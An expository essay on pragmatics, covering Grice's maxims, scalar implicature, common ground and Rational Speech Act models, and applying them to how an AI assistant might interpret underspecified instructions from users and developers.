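# Inferring what people mean when speaker and listener share little context

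## What speakers leave unsaid, and what listeners use to recover it

Pragmatics, a field of linguistics and philosophy, studies how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words they use. The words and the meaning often differ, mostly because speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to supply. This works well between people who know each other and share habits of speech, and less well between strangers.

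Suppose a manager says "Book the usual place for Thursday" to an assistant of ten years. The assistant reserves a table for six at a particular Italian restaurant at half past seven, and asks for the back room because one of the guests is hard of hearing. None of these details are in the instruction. Then the assistant retires, and the manager gives the same instruction to a successor on their first morning. The successor knows English and how offices work, so they can infer that "book" means reserve, that Thursday is probably the coming Thursday, and that there is some place where the manager often goes. But they can't work out which place, how many people or what time by thinking harder. The word "usual" at least shows them that they are missing information. If the manager had said "Book a table for Thursday", the successor might have picked a decent restaurant without suspecting that the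 manager had one in mind.

### Grice's maxims

The standard account of how listeners fill such gaps comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates, or conveys without saying. The listener infers this implicature from the words and the context. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implicates that the garage is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol, since otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

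Grice started from the observation that conversation is usually a joint effort with some accepted purpose. Under what he called the cooperative principle, people expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. He then grouped more specific maxims under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. (A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.)
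- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

These standards matter here as expectations that listeners hold, although they are phrased as commands to speakers. Allott, in *Conversational Implicature*, explains that rational speakers who want to communicate will mostly follow such standards, so a listener can reasonably presume that they do (though linguists doubt that speakers everywhere follow the same ones). The listener then looks for the best explanation of why this person chose these words in these circumstances. Like a medical diagnosis, that explanation can be wrong even when every step in reaching it was sensible.

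Grice also listed what the listener can use: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and other background knowledge. His fifth item is that all of this is available to both parties, and that both know or assume it is. The manager's new assistant has the words and the maxims but lacks the background knowledge that the manager wrongly assumed they shared.

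### From "some" to "not all"

Linguists have studied one kind of implicature more closely than any other, the step from "some" to "not all". An example from Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, shows the working. Laura has received three letters at work, where letters almost always contain cheques. She says on the telephone: "Some of the letters have cheques inside." Literally "some" means at least one, so her sentence is true whether one, two or all three letters contain a cheque. Most listeners will nevertheless conclude that not all of them do. Spelled out along Grice's lines, the reasoning goes like this:

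1. Laura has said that some of the letters have cheques, and nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating.
2. She could have said "all of the letters have cheques". That is no harder to say, and it would have given the listener more of the information the listener wants.
3. If she believed that all of them had cheques, the maxim of Quantity would have led her to say "all". So she does not believe it, or lacks the evidence to say it.
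4. Laura has opened all three letters, so she knows whether all of them have cheques.
5. Since she knows, and does not believe that all of them do, she believes that at least one does not.
6. She can see that the listener is able to reason this far, and she has done nothing to prevent it. So she has implicated that not all of the letters have cheques.

Grice allowed that a listener may grasp an implicature by intuition, without consciously working through an argument of this sort, as long as such an argument could replace the intuition.

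Step 3 shows only that the speaker does not believe all the letters have cheques, and the speaker may not know either way. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". Like "some", this answer is weaker than the listener would want, but here the listener concludes that the speaker does not know the town. John Stuart Mill had seen the point by 1867, in a passage that the handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes. A parent who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, but only by presupposing that the speaker would have known whether they were all there. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also found that the inference depends on what the speaker knows, in an experiment testing the Rational Speech Act model, a Bayesian version of this reasoning.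 When Laura said she had looked at only one or two of the letters, listeners no longer inferred "not all" from "some".

The derivation therefore rests on four assumptions about Laura, any of which can be false while the others are true.

- She is cooperating (steps 1 and 3). Allott repeats a courtroom example from the linguist Stephen Levinson, in which a prosecutor asks whether something happened on many occasions and the defendant answers "Not many". Among friends that would convey that it happened on some. The prosecutor, who cannot count on this, goes on to ask: "Some?"
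- She knows the facts (step 4). If she has opened two letters out of three, "some" may be the strongest thing she can honestly say.
- She had the stronger alternative to hand (step 2). Alternatives are the other things a speaker could have said, against which the listener judges the actual choice of words. Which expressions count is partly a matter of custom. Wayne Davis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, observes that "some" implicates "not all" but does not implicate "not several". A speaker who has not learned this is liable to mislead people.
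- She expects the listener to notice (step 6). Without that expectation the listener may still learn something true, in the way one learns from a croaky voice that somebody has a cold, but Laura has not conveyed it. And if she picked "some" carelessly, with no thought for what anyone would make of it, her choice of word is hardly evidence about the third letter.

The example is unusually easy in one respect, because the unused word "all" provides the content of the implicature. Allott considers it a general weakness of the maxims that they can show that a speaker has implicated something without showing what. When Benjamin offers Amelia chocolate cake and she replies that she is on a diet, the maxim of Relation leads him to look for a connection, but he finds it because he knows how people on diets behave. Similarly, a listener can't use the maxims alone to work out that "the usual place"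 means the Italian restaurant.

### Why a speaker can take an implicature back

Laura can add "in fact, all of them do" without contradicting herself, but not "in fact, none of them do". The conclusion "not all" is cancellable because the listener drew it from Laura's words together with several premises about her. If one of those premises is removed, the conclusion loses its support, but the truth of her sentence doesn't change. A speaker can cancel a conclusion explicitly, by adding a clause, or the context can cancel it, as when everyone knows that Laura has opened only two of the letters. The difference between what a speaker says and what the listener infers also separates lying from misleading. If Amelia is not on a diet, she has lied to Benjamin. If she is on one but means to eat the cake anyway, Allott would say that she has misled him without lying.

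A listener can also learn over time that a particular speaker's implicatures are unreliable. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* with an experimental game in which a builder stacks coloured blocks on instructions from two speakers. One speaker leaves out a detail only when the context supplies it. The other sometimes leaves out a detail when the context suggests the wrong one, but what this speaker does say is reliable. A builder who learns the difference will keep trusting the second speaker's words but stop relying on context to fill in what that speaker leaves out.

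That requires the builder to keep the literal reading separate from the pragmatic reading. The literal reading is what the words alone commit the speaker to, and the pragmatic reading adds inferences about the speaker's intent. A listener who remembers only the pragmatic reading has no literal reading to return to if an inference proves wrong. Bila and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of misunderstanding also need different repairs. A listener who got a word wrong has to correct the word, whereas one who drew a bad inference may have to revise a belief about the speaker.

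### Omissions that exclude and omissions that leave something to fill in

In Laura's case, the listener treats what she did not say as false. In the block game, the listener instead fills in what the speaker left out. A speaker tells the builder to stack three blue blocks, and then to stack "two blocks" to the left of the tower. The builder reaches for two more blue ones, because leaving out the colour implies the expected colour, here that of the last structure.

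Levinson gave each pattern its own rule of thumb, which Allott reports: "What isn't said, isn't" for the excluding kind, and "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified" for the kind that fills something in. (Linguists disagree over whether filled-in content is an implicature at all or a part of what the speaker asserts. For a builder choosing a block it makes little difference, since the builder has to infer the colour either way.)

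The two inferences use different evidence, so they fail in different ways. To exclude something, the listener needs to know what else the speaker could have said and what the speaker knew, whereas filling something in requires knowing what the speaker considers normal, which varies from person to person. Bila and colleagues mention a case from an earlier collection of dialogues between people building together in the video game Minecraft. An architect asked for one more block on a finished row, the builder used the colour of the previous block, and the architect's next message showed that they had not meant that colour.

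Sometimes an instruction can be read in two ways. "Invite Anna and Ben to Thursday's meeting" may mean that Carla should stay away, or the speaker may never have thought to mention Carla, because she always comes to take the minutes. The wording doesn't show which is meant, but an assistant who knows how these meetings run would not notice the ambiguity.

### Common ground

The old assistant has a kind of shared knowledge, called common ground, that the new one lacks. Bart Geurts introduces it with two cases in *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024). In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and separately sends Barney the same message, so neither man knows that the other has been told. In the second, she sends one email to both of them, and her visit becomes common ground because each man takes it for granted and assumes the other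 does too.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made common ground central to the study of conversation. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines something as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Stalnaker chose "accept" over "believe" because people often go along with things they think are false. If Alice calls someone "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, Bob may let it pass because he can tell whom she means.

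The "and so on" is awkward as a description of how people think. The psychologist Herbert Clark, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calculates that even four levels of the regress would give two people 30 propositions to check. He defines common ground more loosely, as everything that the members of a group think they jointly know, believe, perceive or assume. An account that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis is more plausible than the regress. In it, people rely on a shared basis, which is evidence that both of them have and that shows each of them the other has it too. For example, when two people agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon, their agreement is the shared basis.

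Clark distinguishes two kinds of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group. Two people who each know that the other is a paediatrician can assume they share a great deal of medical knowledge, and two San Franciscans can say "Noe Valley" without explaining it. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have experienced together, including every conversation they have had. In the manager's instruction, "book" and "Thursday" need only communal common ground, which the new assistant has from the first day, but "the usual place" needs personal common ground.

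Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties take different things to be common ground. Some defects are easy to repair. If Alice asks of Bob's baby daughter "how old is he?", Bob can see exactly what she has wrong and answer "she is ten months old". Repair is harder when the listener can tell that the speaker is presupposing something but not what. Suppose Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says "she is the senior senator from California". Bob does not know which woman she means, so, like the new assistant, he cannot go along with the speaker's assumption because he does not know what it is.

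When other clues fail, the listener can ask. Grounding means checking and confirming, during a conversation, that the listener has understood. In an exchange that Clark quotes, Roger stumbles while asking Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "Have a car?", he says yes, and then she answers that they don't. Most grounding is less noticeable, such as a "yeah" or an "uh-huh", and people stop once they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. A newspaper reporter gets no such feedback and must guess what readers already know. An assistant who gets a one-line instruction from a manager about to board a plane has little more chance to check what the manager meant.

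### AI systems and their principals

AI systems now also receive instructions of this sort. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system follows and on whose behalf it acts, and one system may have several. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names three kinds of principal for them: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its programming interface, and the end users.

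According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models in most cases have no knowledge of previous interactions, and they cannot see or hear what the user sees and hears. That removes most of the basis for personal common ground. Clark thinks chatbots also have little communal common ground, because they belong to no profession, church or college and share only the community of English speakers with their users. This seems to understate what models know, since their training text includes a great deal that paediatricians and physicists wrote for their colleagues. But common ground also requires each side to expect the other to have that knowledge. A physicist starting a chat does not know how much physics to take for granted, and the model does not know that the user is a physicist.

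Sometimes only one party lacks context. A user who has worked with the same assistant for months may reasonably write "the usual place", while the system starts the session with no record of any restaurant. Operators write their instructions before any particular user appears, and users usually do not see them, so the system may share information with the operator or the user that the other lacks. In an example of Clark's, a theatre audience watching *Hamlet* keeps track of similar differences: Gertrude knows Polonius is behind the wall hanging, Hamlet does not, and Gertrude knows that he does not.

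## How an inference depends on assumptions about the speaker

A software developer types "update the staging config" to a coding assistant. Staging is the copy of a system on which a team tries out changes, production is the copy that customers use, and each has its own configuration file. The developer may want only the staging file changed, or both files may need the change and the developer mentioned only one. The words fit either case, so the assistant has to decide how much to infer from the fact that the developer didn't mention production.

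The reasoning about Laura's letters would favour "staging only", because a developer who wanted both could easily have said so. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model expresses that argument as a calculation, which shows how strong the conclusion is and which assumptions it depends on.

### The arithmetic

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the basic model from three imagined people. The simplest is a literal listener, who takes a sentence at face value and rules out only what would make it false:

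$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [[u]](s) \cdot P(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state of affairs (what the developer needs), $u$ is an utterance, and $u(s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. $P(s)$ is the prior, or how likely the listener thought each state was before hearing anything. The sign $\propto$ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The literal listener normally starts with equal priors, so "update the staging config" leaves the two states with a probability of one half each, while "update both configs" rules out one of them.

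The speaker chooses words by imagining what this literal listener would make of them:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$C(u)$ is the effort of saying $u$, and the rationality parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful sentence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $C(u) = 0$ for every sentence, the speaker picks each sentence in proportion to the chance that it leads the literal listener to the right state. A developer who needs only staging cannot truthfully say "both", so they always say "staging". If a developer needs both, the literal listener infers this with probability 1 from "both" and 1/2 from "staging", so the developer says "both" with probability 2/3 and "staging" with probability 1/3.

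The pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the words to the speaker's reason for choosing them:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \cdot P(s)$$

With equal priors, "staging only" scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and "both" scores 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.17. After rescaling, the probability of "staging only" is 0.75, up from 0.50. The developer's silence about production is therefore some evidence for "staging only", but not enough for the assistant to be sure.

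Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's equation multiplies factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The basic version leaves out relevance. To add it, a modeller has to specify what the conversation is about, so that the equation counts only information on that topic as informative.

### What the 0.75 takes for granted

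The calculation needs a list of alternative sentences, which so far has had two. If the listener adds a third, "update only the staging config", a developer who needs only staging has a better sentence available and says the plain one just a third of the time, as often as a developer who needs both. The probability of "staging only" falls back to 0.50. To recover the inference, the listener must assume that "only" takes more effort or seldom comes to mind. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how this developer talks, and Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that RSA modellers have no settled method for choosing the alternatives. Effort also affects the result with the original two sentences. If naming both files is enough trouble to halve the appeal of the longer sentence, the probability of "staging only" drops from 0.75 to 0.67.

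The listener must also assume a meaning for each word. If the developer's team uses "the staging config" for a shared file that feeds both environments, the calculation starts from the wrong place, and more careful reasoning about alternatives won't help. (A more elaborate listener can keep several meanings open and infer which one the speaker is using.)

The inference also depends on what the developer knows. A developer who has not checked whether production has the same fault cannot honestly ask for the change in both places, and will say "staging" whether or not production needs it. The sentence is then equally likely in either case, so the answer is again 0.50. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's listeners made the same allowance for incomplete knowledge when Laura had not opened all her letters.

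Finally, the listener assumes that the developer chose the words with some care, which the parameter $\alpha$ partly represents. Raising $\alpha$ to 4 gives a probability of 0.94 that the developer means staging only. Lowering it to 0, which describes a speaker who picks any true sentence at random, gives 0.67. Scontras and colleagues say that $\alpha$ generally has no direct theoretical interpretation and that researchers usually fit it to their data. The figure of 0.75 therefore illustrates the reasoning and does not measure how often real developers mean staging only.

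Lowering $\alpha$ is also a poor description of carelessness. People who don't think about what they are leaving out don't choose at random among true sentences. They say the thing in front of them. A better description uses pragmatic reliability, $k$: the probability that a speaker's omissions were choices made with the listener's inference in mind. With probability $k$ the developer behaves like the RSA speaker, and otherwise they say "staging" in either case, perhaps because that was the file open on their screen. The chance of hearing "staging" from a developer who needs both is then

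$$k \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + (1 - k) \cdot 1$$

The table gives the resulting probability that the developer wants staging only, for a listener with equal priors and for one with a prior of 0.8 on "both".

| Pragmatic reliability | Equal priors | Prior of 0.8 on "both" |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| $k = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| $k = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A fully reliable speaker's silence about production triples the odds on "staging only", whatever those odds were. At $k = 0.5$ it raises them by half, and at $k = 0$ it doesn't change them. So as reliability falls, the listener relies more on their own prior. An assistant that has mostly seen projects where the two files change together will be 80 per cent confident that this developer wants production changed too, though nothing the developer wrote supports this. A colleague's prior would probably come from this team and project, while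 a stranger's comes from other teams and projects.

(The right-hand column keeps equal priors for the imagined literal listener, which is the usual practice in games of this kind. If that listener also expected "both" with probability 0.8, the top figure would be 0.36 instead of 0.43.)

### When the words and the prior disagree

The 0.43 means the listener still thinks both files probably need the change, even though the developer is perfectly reliable and the omission implicates that production should stay as it is. Scontras and colleagues explain this by separating what an utterance conveys from what the listener ends up believing. They take the listener's belief after the pragmatic reading and subtract the belief the literal reading alone would have produced. For "staging only" the gain is 0.43 − 0.20 = 0.23, so the listener has understood the hint but has other grounds for doubting it.

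A listener in this position might reconsider their assumptions about the speaker. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) extends the model so that the listener jointly infers what the speaker means and what kind of speaker this is. If the listener starts with even odds that the developer is reliable and equal priors on the two needs, hearing "staging" lowers the probability of reliability from 0.50 to 0.40, because an unreliable developer always says it. With the 0.8 prior, it drops to 0.32. This is a bit worrying, because a listener who wrongly expects "both" will tend to mistake a careful speaker for a careless one, and will then have less reason to let that speaker's words correct the expectation.

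The listener might instead reconsider the prior. In an experiment that Scontras and colleagues describe, people read that John threw 15 marbles into a pool and that Kevin, who was watching, said "Some of the marbles sank". Marbles practically always sink, yet readers concluded that some of these had not. The researchers explained this with a listener who decides that the situation must be abnormal. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World* (He and Kaiser, 2025) presents RSA listeners that can revise their view of the world, their view of the speaker's rationality, or both. In the combined model, lower speaker rationality goes with less suspicion that the world is strange, as one would expect if either explanation for the odd remark makes the other less necessary. The coding assistant has only one sentence of evidence for choosing between the same two explanations.

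### Identity, fidelity and knowledge

So far the listener has held one belief about the speaker's care and another about what people generally need. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, make both depend on who is speaking. An interlocutor is a partner in conversation, and their model describes a partner by three quantities:

- Identity ($\Pi$) covers age, dialect, role and so on. It determines which messages the partner typically means and which form they typically use for each. A British speaker's usual word for the cover of a car engine is "bonnet", an American's is "hood".
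- Fidelity ($\Phi$) is how reliably the partner's utterances keep to those forms. With probability $\Phi$ a message comes out close to its usual form, and otherwise it comes out as any form at all.
- Knowledge ($\Lambda$) is how reliably the partner's messages keep to what a knowledgeable person of that identity would mean. With probability $\Lambda$ the message is one of those, and otherwise all messages are equally likely.

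The listener recovers a message $m$ from an utterance $u$ with the formula

$$P(m \mid u; \Pi, \Phi, \Lambda) \propto P(u \mid m; \Pi, \Phi) \cdot P(m; \Pi, \Lambda)$$

The inference multiplies a likelihood by a prior, as the pragmatic listener's equation does. Assumptions about the speaker's fidelity affect only the likelihood, those about knowledge affect only the prior, and those about identity affect both. In Wu and Cai's illustration, an utterance from a partner with a fidelity of 0.92 is about seventy times as likely if the partner meant one message rather than another. At a fidelity of 0.18, it is only about four times as likely, and a moderately strong prior for the other message can outweigh this evidence.

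Knowledge has a less obvious effect. Suppose that experienced engineers on a project want both files changed 80 per cent of the time. For a developer whose knowledge the assistant trusts completely, the prior on "both" is 0.8. For one it regards as knowing nothing about the project, the prior flattens to 0.5. Putting those two priors through the RSA calculation, with full reliability, gives 0.43 for the expert and 0.75 for the novice. The novice's words carry more weight, because the listener has no firm expectation to set against them. In practice a listener who takes someone for a novice will probably also doubt their choice of words, which pulls the other way. (Knowledge here is the listener's one-sided estimate, not common ground.)

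Wu and Cai built the model to explain why people who think a partner has a weak command of the language, as they may on hearing a strong foreign accent, rely less on that partner's words when listening but put more effort into their own words when speaking. This is puzzling because a low opinion of a partner might be expected to reduce effort in both roles. In the model, both adjustments come from the belief that fidelity is low. When fidelity is low, many different messages could have produced the same utterance, so the words do little to distinguish between them and the listener relies more on the prior. A speaker uses the same formula to estimate how likely the partner is to recover the message from a given utterance. If the partner often misses things, a short utterance will probably fail, so extra words are worth the effort. For example, a speaker who would ask a competent adult for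 "the cup" would ask a small child for "the red cup on the table".

Beliefs alone can produce the extra effort. In one set of experiments that Wu and Cai review, people reused a computer's words more often when a start-up screen presented the computer as basic rather than advanced, although the two systems behaved identically.

In the model, however, falling back on a prior takes listeners no effort, whereas every word a speaker adds takes effort and achieves little with a very unreliable partner. Wu and Cai therefore predict that as fidelity falls, listeners will increasingly discount what they hear, up to a limit set by the prior, but speakers will add detail only up to a point and then give up.

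The best evidence for separating fidelity from knowledge comes from people reading text that they believe a language model wrote. In a study by Rao and colleagues, which Wu and Cai discuss, implausible words produced a smaller brain response, and grammatical errors a larger late one, when readers attributed the sentences to a language model rather than a person. These opposite effects are hard to explain with a single scale of competence, but they make sense if readers trusted the model's grammar and distrusted its facts. Wu and Cai expect this distrust of the model's facts to fade as models improve.

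The model is new and mostly reinterprets experiments that others had already run. Its boldest assumption is that a partner has the same fidelity as a speaker and as a listener. Wu and Cai propose testing this by checking whether people who have learned to discount someone's utterances start explaining things more fully to that person. They concede that the assumption may fail for machines, since people may expect a system to mishear them even if it writes fluently.

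Fidelity also fails to separate doubts about a speaker's words from doubts about their omissions. In the developer example, an assistant that assigns the developer low fidelity must allow that they typed "staging" and meant production, whereas one that assigns low pragmatic reliability can still be sure that staging needs updating and doubt only what the silence about production means. Wu and Cai explain failed implicatures mainly through low fidelity, but this fits badly with the speaker in Bila and colleagues' block game whose stated words were dependable and whose omissions were not. A listener who lowered that speaker's fidelity would also discount the dependable words.

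### Different words and different depths

Speaker and listener can also differ in how many steps of reasoning each expects of the other. A developer might expect a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one. If this developer needs both files, saying "staging" would succeed only a quarter of the time, so they say it one time in five instead of one in three. A listener who knows this can assign "staging only" a probability of 0.83. A listener who stops one step earlier assigns it 0.75, and a literal listener assigns it 0.50. Most of the gain comes from the first step, so underestimating a careful speaker by one further step lowers the probability only slightly.

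Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated such mismatches with a listener that had also learned the vocabulary imperfectly. In their game, the listener saw several pictures of coloured shapes and had to pick the one the speaker was describing. The speaker's message was one or two words long and named the colour, the shape or both. The speaker was a program that followed the RSA equations and was given the exact meaning of every word. The listener was a neural network that learned the words from examples and picked the right picture 91.2 per cent of the time under the easiest conditions. The researchers then made the game harder by using five pictures that shared more features, and varied how deeply each side reasoned without retraining the listener.

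| | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker who plans for a literal listener | 85.5% correct | 85.6% correct |
| Speaker who plans for a pragmatic listener | 80.5% correct | 81.2% correct |

Upgrading the listener gained 0.7 percentage points with the terser speaker and practically nothing with the more explicit one. Switching to the more explicit speaker, which planned for a literal listener, gained between four and five points, though it raised the average message length only from 1.09 words to 1.24. Naszádi and colleagues attribute this to the listener's faulty vocabulary. A second word gives the listener another chance when it has misunderstood the first, whereas a clever inference from a misunderstood word is still wrong. The terse speaker wrongly assumed that the listener knew the words as well as it did.

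Reasoning depth mattered more while the listener was still learning the words. Both kinds of listener learned better from the explicit speaker than from the terse one. Literal learners reached 80.7 per cent with the explicit speaker and 79.1 with the terse one, while learners that took the speaker's reasoning into account reached 84.8 and 83.2. But a reasoning learner taught by the terse speaker did about as well as a literal learner taught by the explicit one when the researchers tested both with pragmatic reasoning switched on. A learner who knows that a speaker is leaving out the obvious will not mistake the omission for a fact about what the word means.

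These conditions were artificially simple, with only six colours and five shapes. The exact calculation compares every message the speaker could have sent, which is feasible for a few dozen messages but not for ordinary English. Still, the results suggest that when two parties may not share a vocabulary, it will help more for the speaker to give a fuller message than for the listener to reason more cleverly.

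### Do people reason like this?

Proponents of RSA mostly agree that nobody does these sums. Goodman and Frank present it as a description of the problem a listener has to solve and of what a good solution looks like, and leave open how the brain reaches one. They also point out that the "rational" in the name refers to what listeners assume about speakers. Actual speakers are often egocentric and make mistakes. In several experiments, people did no better than chance when a puzzle required more than the basic number of recursive steps, though in a later experiment about 15 per cent of participants showed signs of going deeper.

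This reply answers complaints about mental arithmetic, but some of the evidence concerns the answers people give, not how they reach them. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared RSA with a much simpler model of the listener, which used only the literal meanings of words and the prior probability that someone would refer to each object. Across three experiments with one-shot games on the web, RSA fitted people's choices well, but no better than the simpler model did. Even a correct choice may not show successful reasoning, and Mayn and Demberg (2023) argue in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* that researchers need to ask participants how they arrived at their choices.

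In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025) told participants that the messages came from a simple computer program that picked any true message at random. Suppose the display contains a green square and a green triangle, and the program has a message for "triangle" but none for "square". It would send "green" every time for the square but only half the time for the triangle, so when the message is "green", the probability that it refers to the square is two thirds. The developer example has the same structure and gave the same probability (0.67) for a speaker who chooses at random among true sentences.

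Hardly anyone gave that answer. Of the 79 people in the analysis, one did so consistently in the first round, and most split their bets evenly between the two objects. The researchers then had about half of them list all the messages that were true of each object before betting. These participants made the lists almost perfectly and went on splitting their bets evenly. Mayn and colleagues conclude that people readily reason about what a speaker intends but do not weigh up alternative messages when no intention lies behind them. (They allow that people may do better with familiar words than with a new set of symbols. A participant might also have assumed that the program referred more often to objects with more names, which would make an even split correct.)

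This fits poorly with RSA as a description of people, because every version with a pragmatic listener predicts two thirds here. It fits better with the version that includes pragmatic reliability, in which a speaker who pays no attention to the listener's inference doesn't change the odds. The participants behaved as if $k$ were 0. People also seem to adjust their inferences by degrees when the speaker is a person. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) found that people drew weaker inferences from an ambiguous message, or none, when they thought a four-year-old had sent it.

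A listener can also rely on habit, having learned that people who name one file usually mean only that file. The habit saves them the calculation but depends on the same assumptions. They learned it from speakers who had certain alternatives in mind, knew certain things and took a certain amount of care, so it will mislead them about a new speaker who differs in any of these respects.

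## When the listener misjudges what the speaker knows

If Laura has opened all three of her letters and says "some of the letters have cheques inside", she conveys that not all of them do, but if she has opened only two, she may just mean that she has not seen them all. A listener who wrongly assumes she has opened all three may rule out a cheque that is in the unopened letter, although Laura has said nothing false or misleading. A listener who underestimates what she knows goes on hoping for three cheques after she has in effect told them there are fewer.

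### Betting on Laura's letters

The RSA speaker in the developer example knew exactly what was needed. Goodman and Stuhlmüller allow for a speaker who has seen only part of the facts. She makes an observation $o$ and chooses her words by averaging over the states that it leaves open:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid o) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u)\Big)$$

Suppose Laura has opened two of three letters and found two cheques. The third letter may be empty, which would make "all" false. A literal listener who heard "all" would give that state a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so one such possibility is enough to stop Laura saying "all". She says "some" instead, because it is true either way.

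The listener knows how many letters Laura opened but not what she found, and so adds up the probabilities over everything she might have found. The table shows the results for a listener with equal priors on one, two and three cheques, with $\alpha = 1$ and "none", "some" and "all" as the alternatives.

| Letters opened | One cheque | Two cheques | Three cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
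| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When Laura has opened just one letter, "some" is evidence for three cheques, because the letter she happened to open had a cheque in it, and that is more likely the more cheques there are.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller ran two experiments, each with 50 people recruited online. Participants read short stories like Laura's, in which three objects almost always had some property. The speaker said she had inspected one, two or three of the objects, and then that some of them had the property. Participants divided an imaginary $100 in bets on how many objects had the property, before and after the remark. They then divided another $100 between the speaker knowing the exact number and not knowing it. The property had to be common because otherwise someone might have bet against "all three" simply because it seemed unlikely from the start.

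People bet far less on three than on two when the speaker had inspected all three objects, but not when she had inspected only one or two, so the implicature was lost when her knowledge was incomplete.

However, many participants did not fully believe what the speaker said she had seen. When she said she had looked at one object, participants still put an average of $27 on her knowing the exact total, and $35 when she said two. Perhaps they thought she had found out some other way. The clean result comes from participants who accepted her account, because Goodman and Stuhlmüller first excluded every response in which the participant had put less than $70 on the expected answer about whether she knew the total. That left 44 of the 50 responses for the fully informed speaker, but only 32 for the speaker who had seen one object and 29 for the one who had seen two.

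They then restored the discarded answers and gave the model each participant's bets on the prior and on the speaker's knowledge. The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the average bets, compared with 0.96 for the filtered answers, and the median correlation for individual participants was 0.75. This suggests that the doubters reasoned much like everyone else but started from a different estimate of what the speaker knew.

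The second experiment replaced "some" with number words and produced a finer pattern. When the speaker had inspected everything, people took "one" to mean exactly one. They did not treat the number as an upper limit when she said "one" after looking at one object, or "two" after looking at two. When she had looked at two letters and said that one had a cheque, people bet less on three cheques than on one, but no less on two than on one. This makes sense because one of the two letters she opened must be empty, while the third may or may not contain a cheque.

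Goodman and Stuhlmüller argue that this partial effect is hard to explain if the speaker's ignorance can only cancel an implicature. But participants may have taken "the letters" to mean the ones she had opened and "one" to mean exactly one, which would produce the same bets. The result for "some" is harder to explain this way, because "some but not all of the two I opened" would have ruled out a total of three.

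### When the listener has to guess how much the speaker has seen

Speakers rarely announce how much they know, as Laura did when she said how many letters she had opened. In *RSA models with partially informed speakers*, Schwarz works out what a listener concludes when unsure what the speaker knows. In one example, a speaker says that there is apple juice, and the listener wonders about orange juice. A listener who is certain that the speaker knows about both concludes that there is no orange juice. One who starts out 70 per cent sure that the speaker knows about both ends up 82 per cent confident that there is none, with the other 18 per cent on the possibility that there is some and the speaker doesn't know.

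Schwarz also describes an inference that the simple models get wrong. If someone says out of the blue that some of the apples are red, most people would probably conclude that the speaker has seen all the apples and that not all of them are red. They seem to assume that a speaker is informed unless something suggests otherwise. This assumption is sensible among people who mostly talk about what they know, but it is risky with a developer who has looked at only one of two configuration files.

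Readers pick up on indirect signs of what a speaker knows. In *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, Bergen and Grodner (2012) had people read short texts at their own pace. In one example (quoted in *Perspective-taking in deriving implicatures*, Katsos, Gonzales de Linares and colleagues, 2023), the narrator has either "meticulously compiled" an investment report or "skimmed" it, and goes on: "Some of the real-estate investments lost money." The next sentence begins with "The rest", which is easier to follow if the reader has already inferred that some investments did not lose money.

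People read "some of the" more slowly and "the rest" more quickly after the meticulous narrator than after the skimming one. The narrator's knowledge seems to have affected the inference within a few words. Bergen and Grodner found no such effect when the text stated the same meaning literally, which suggests that the difference came from the inference and not from the opening sentence.

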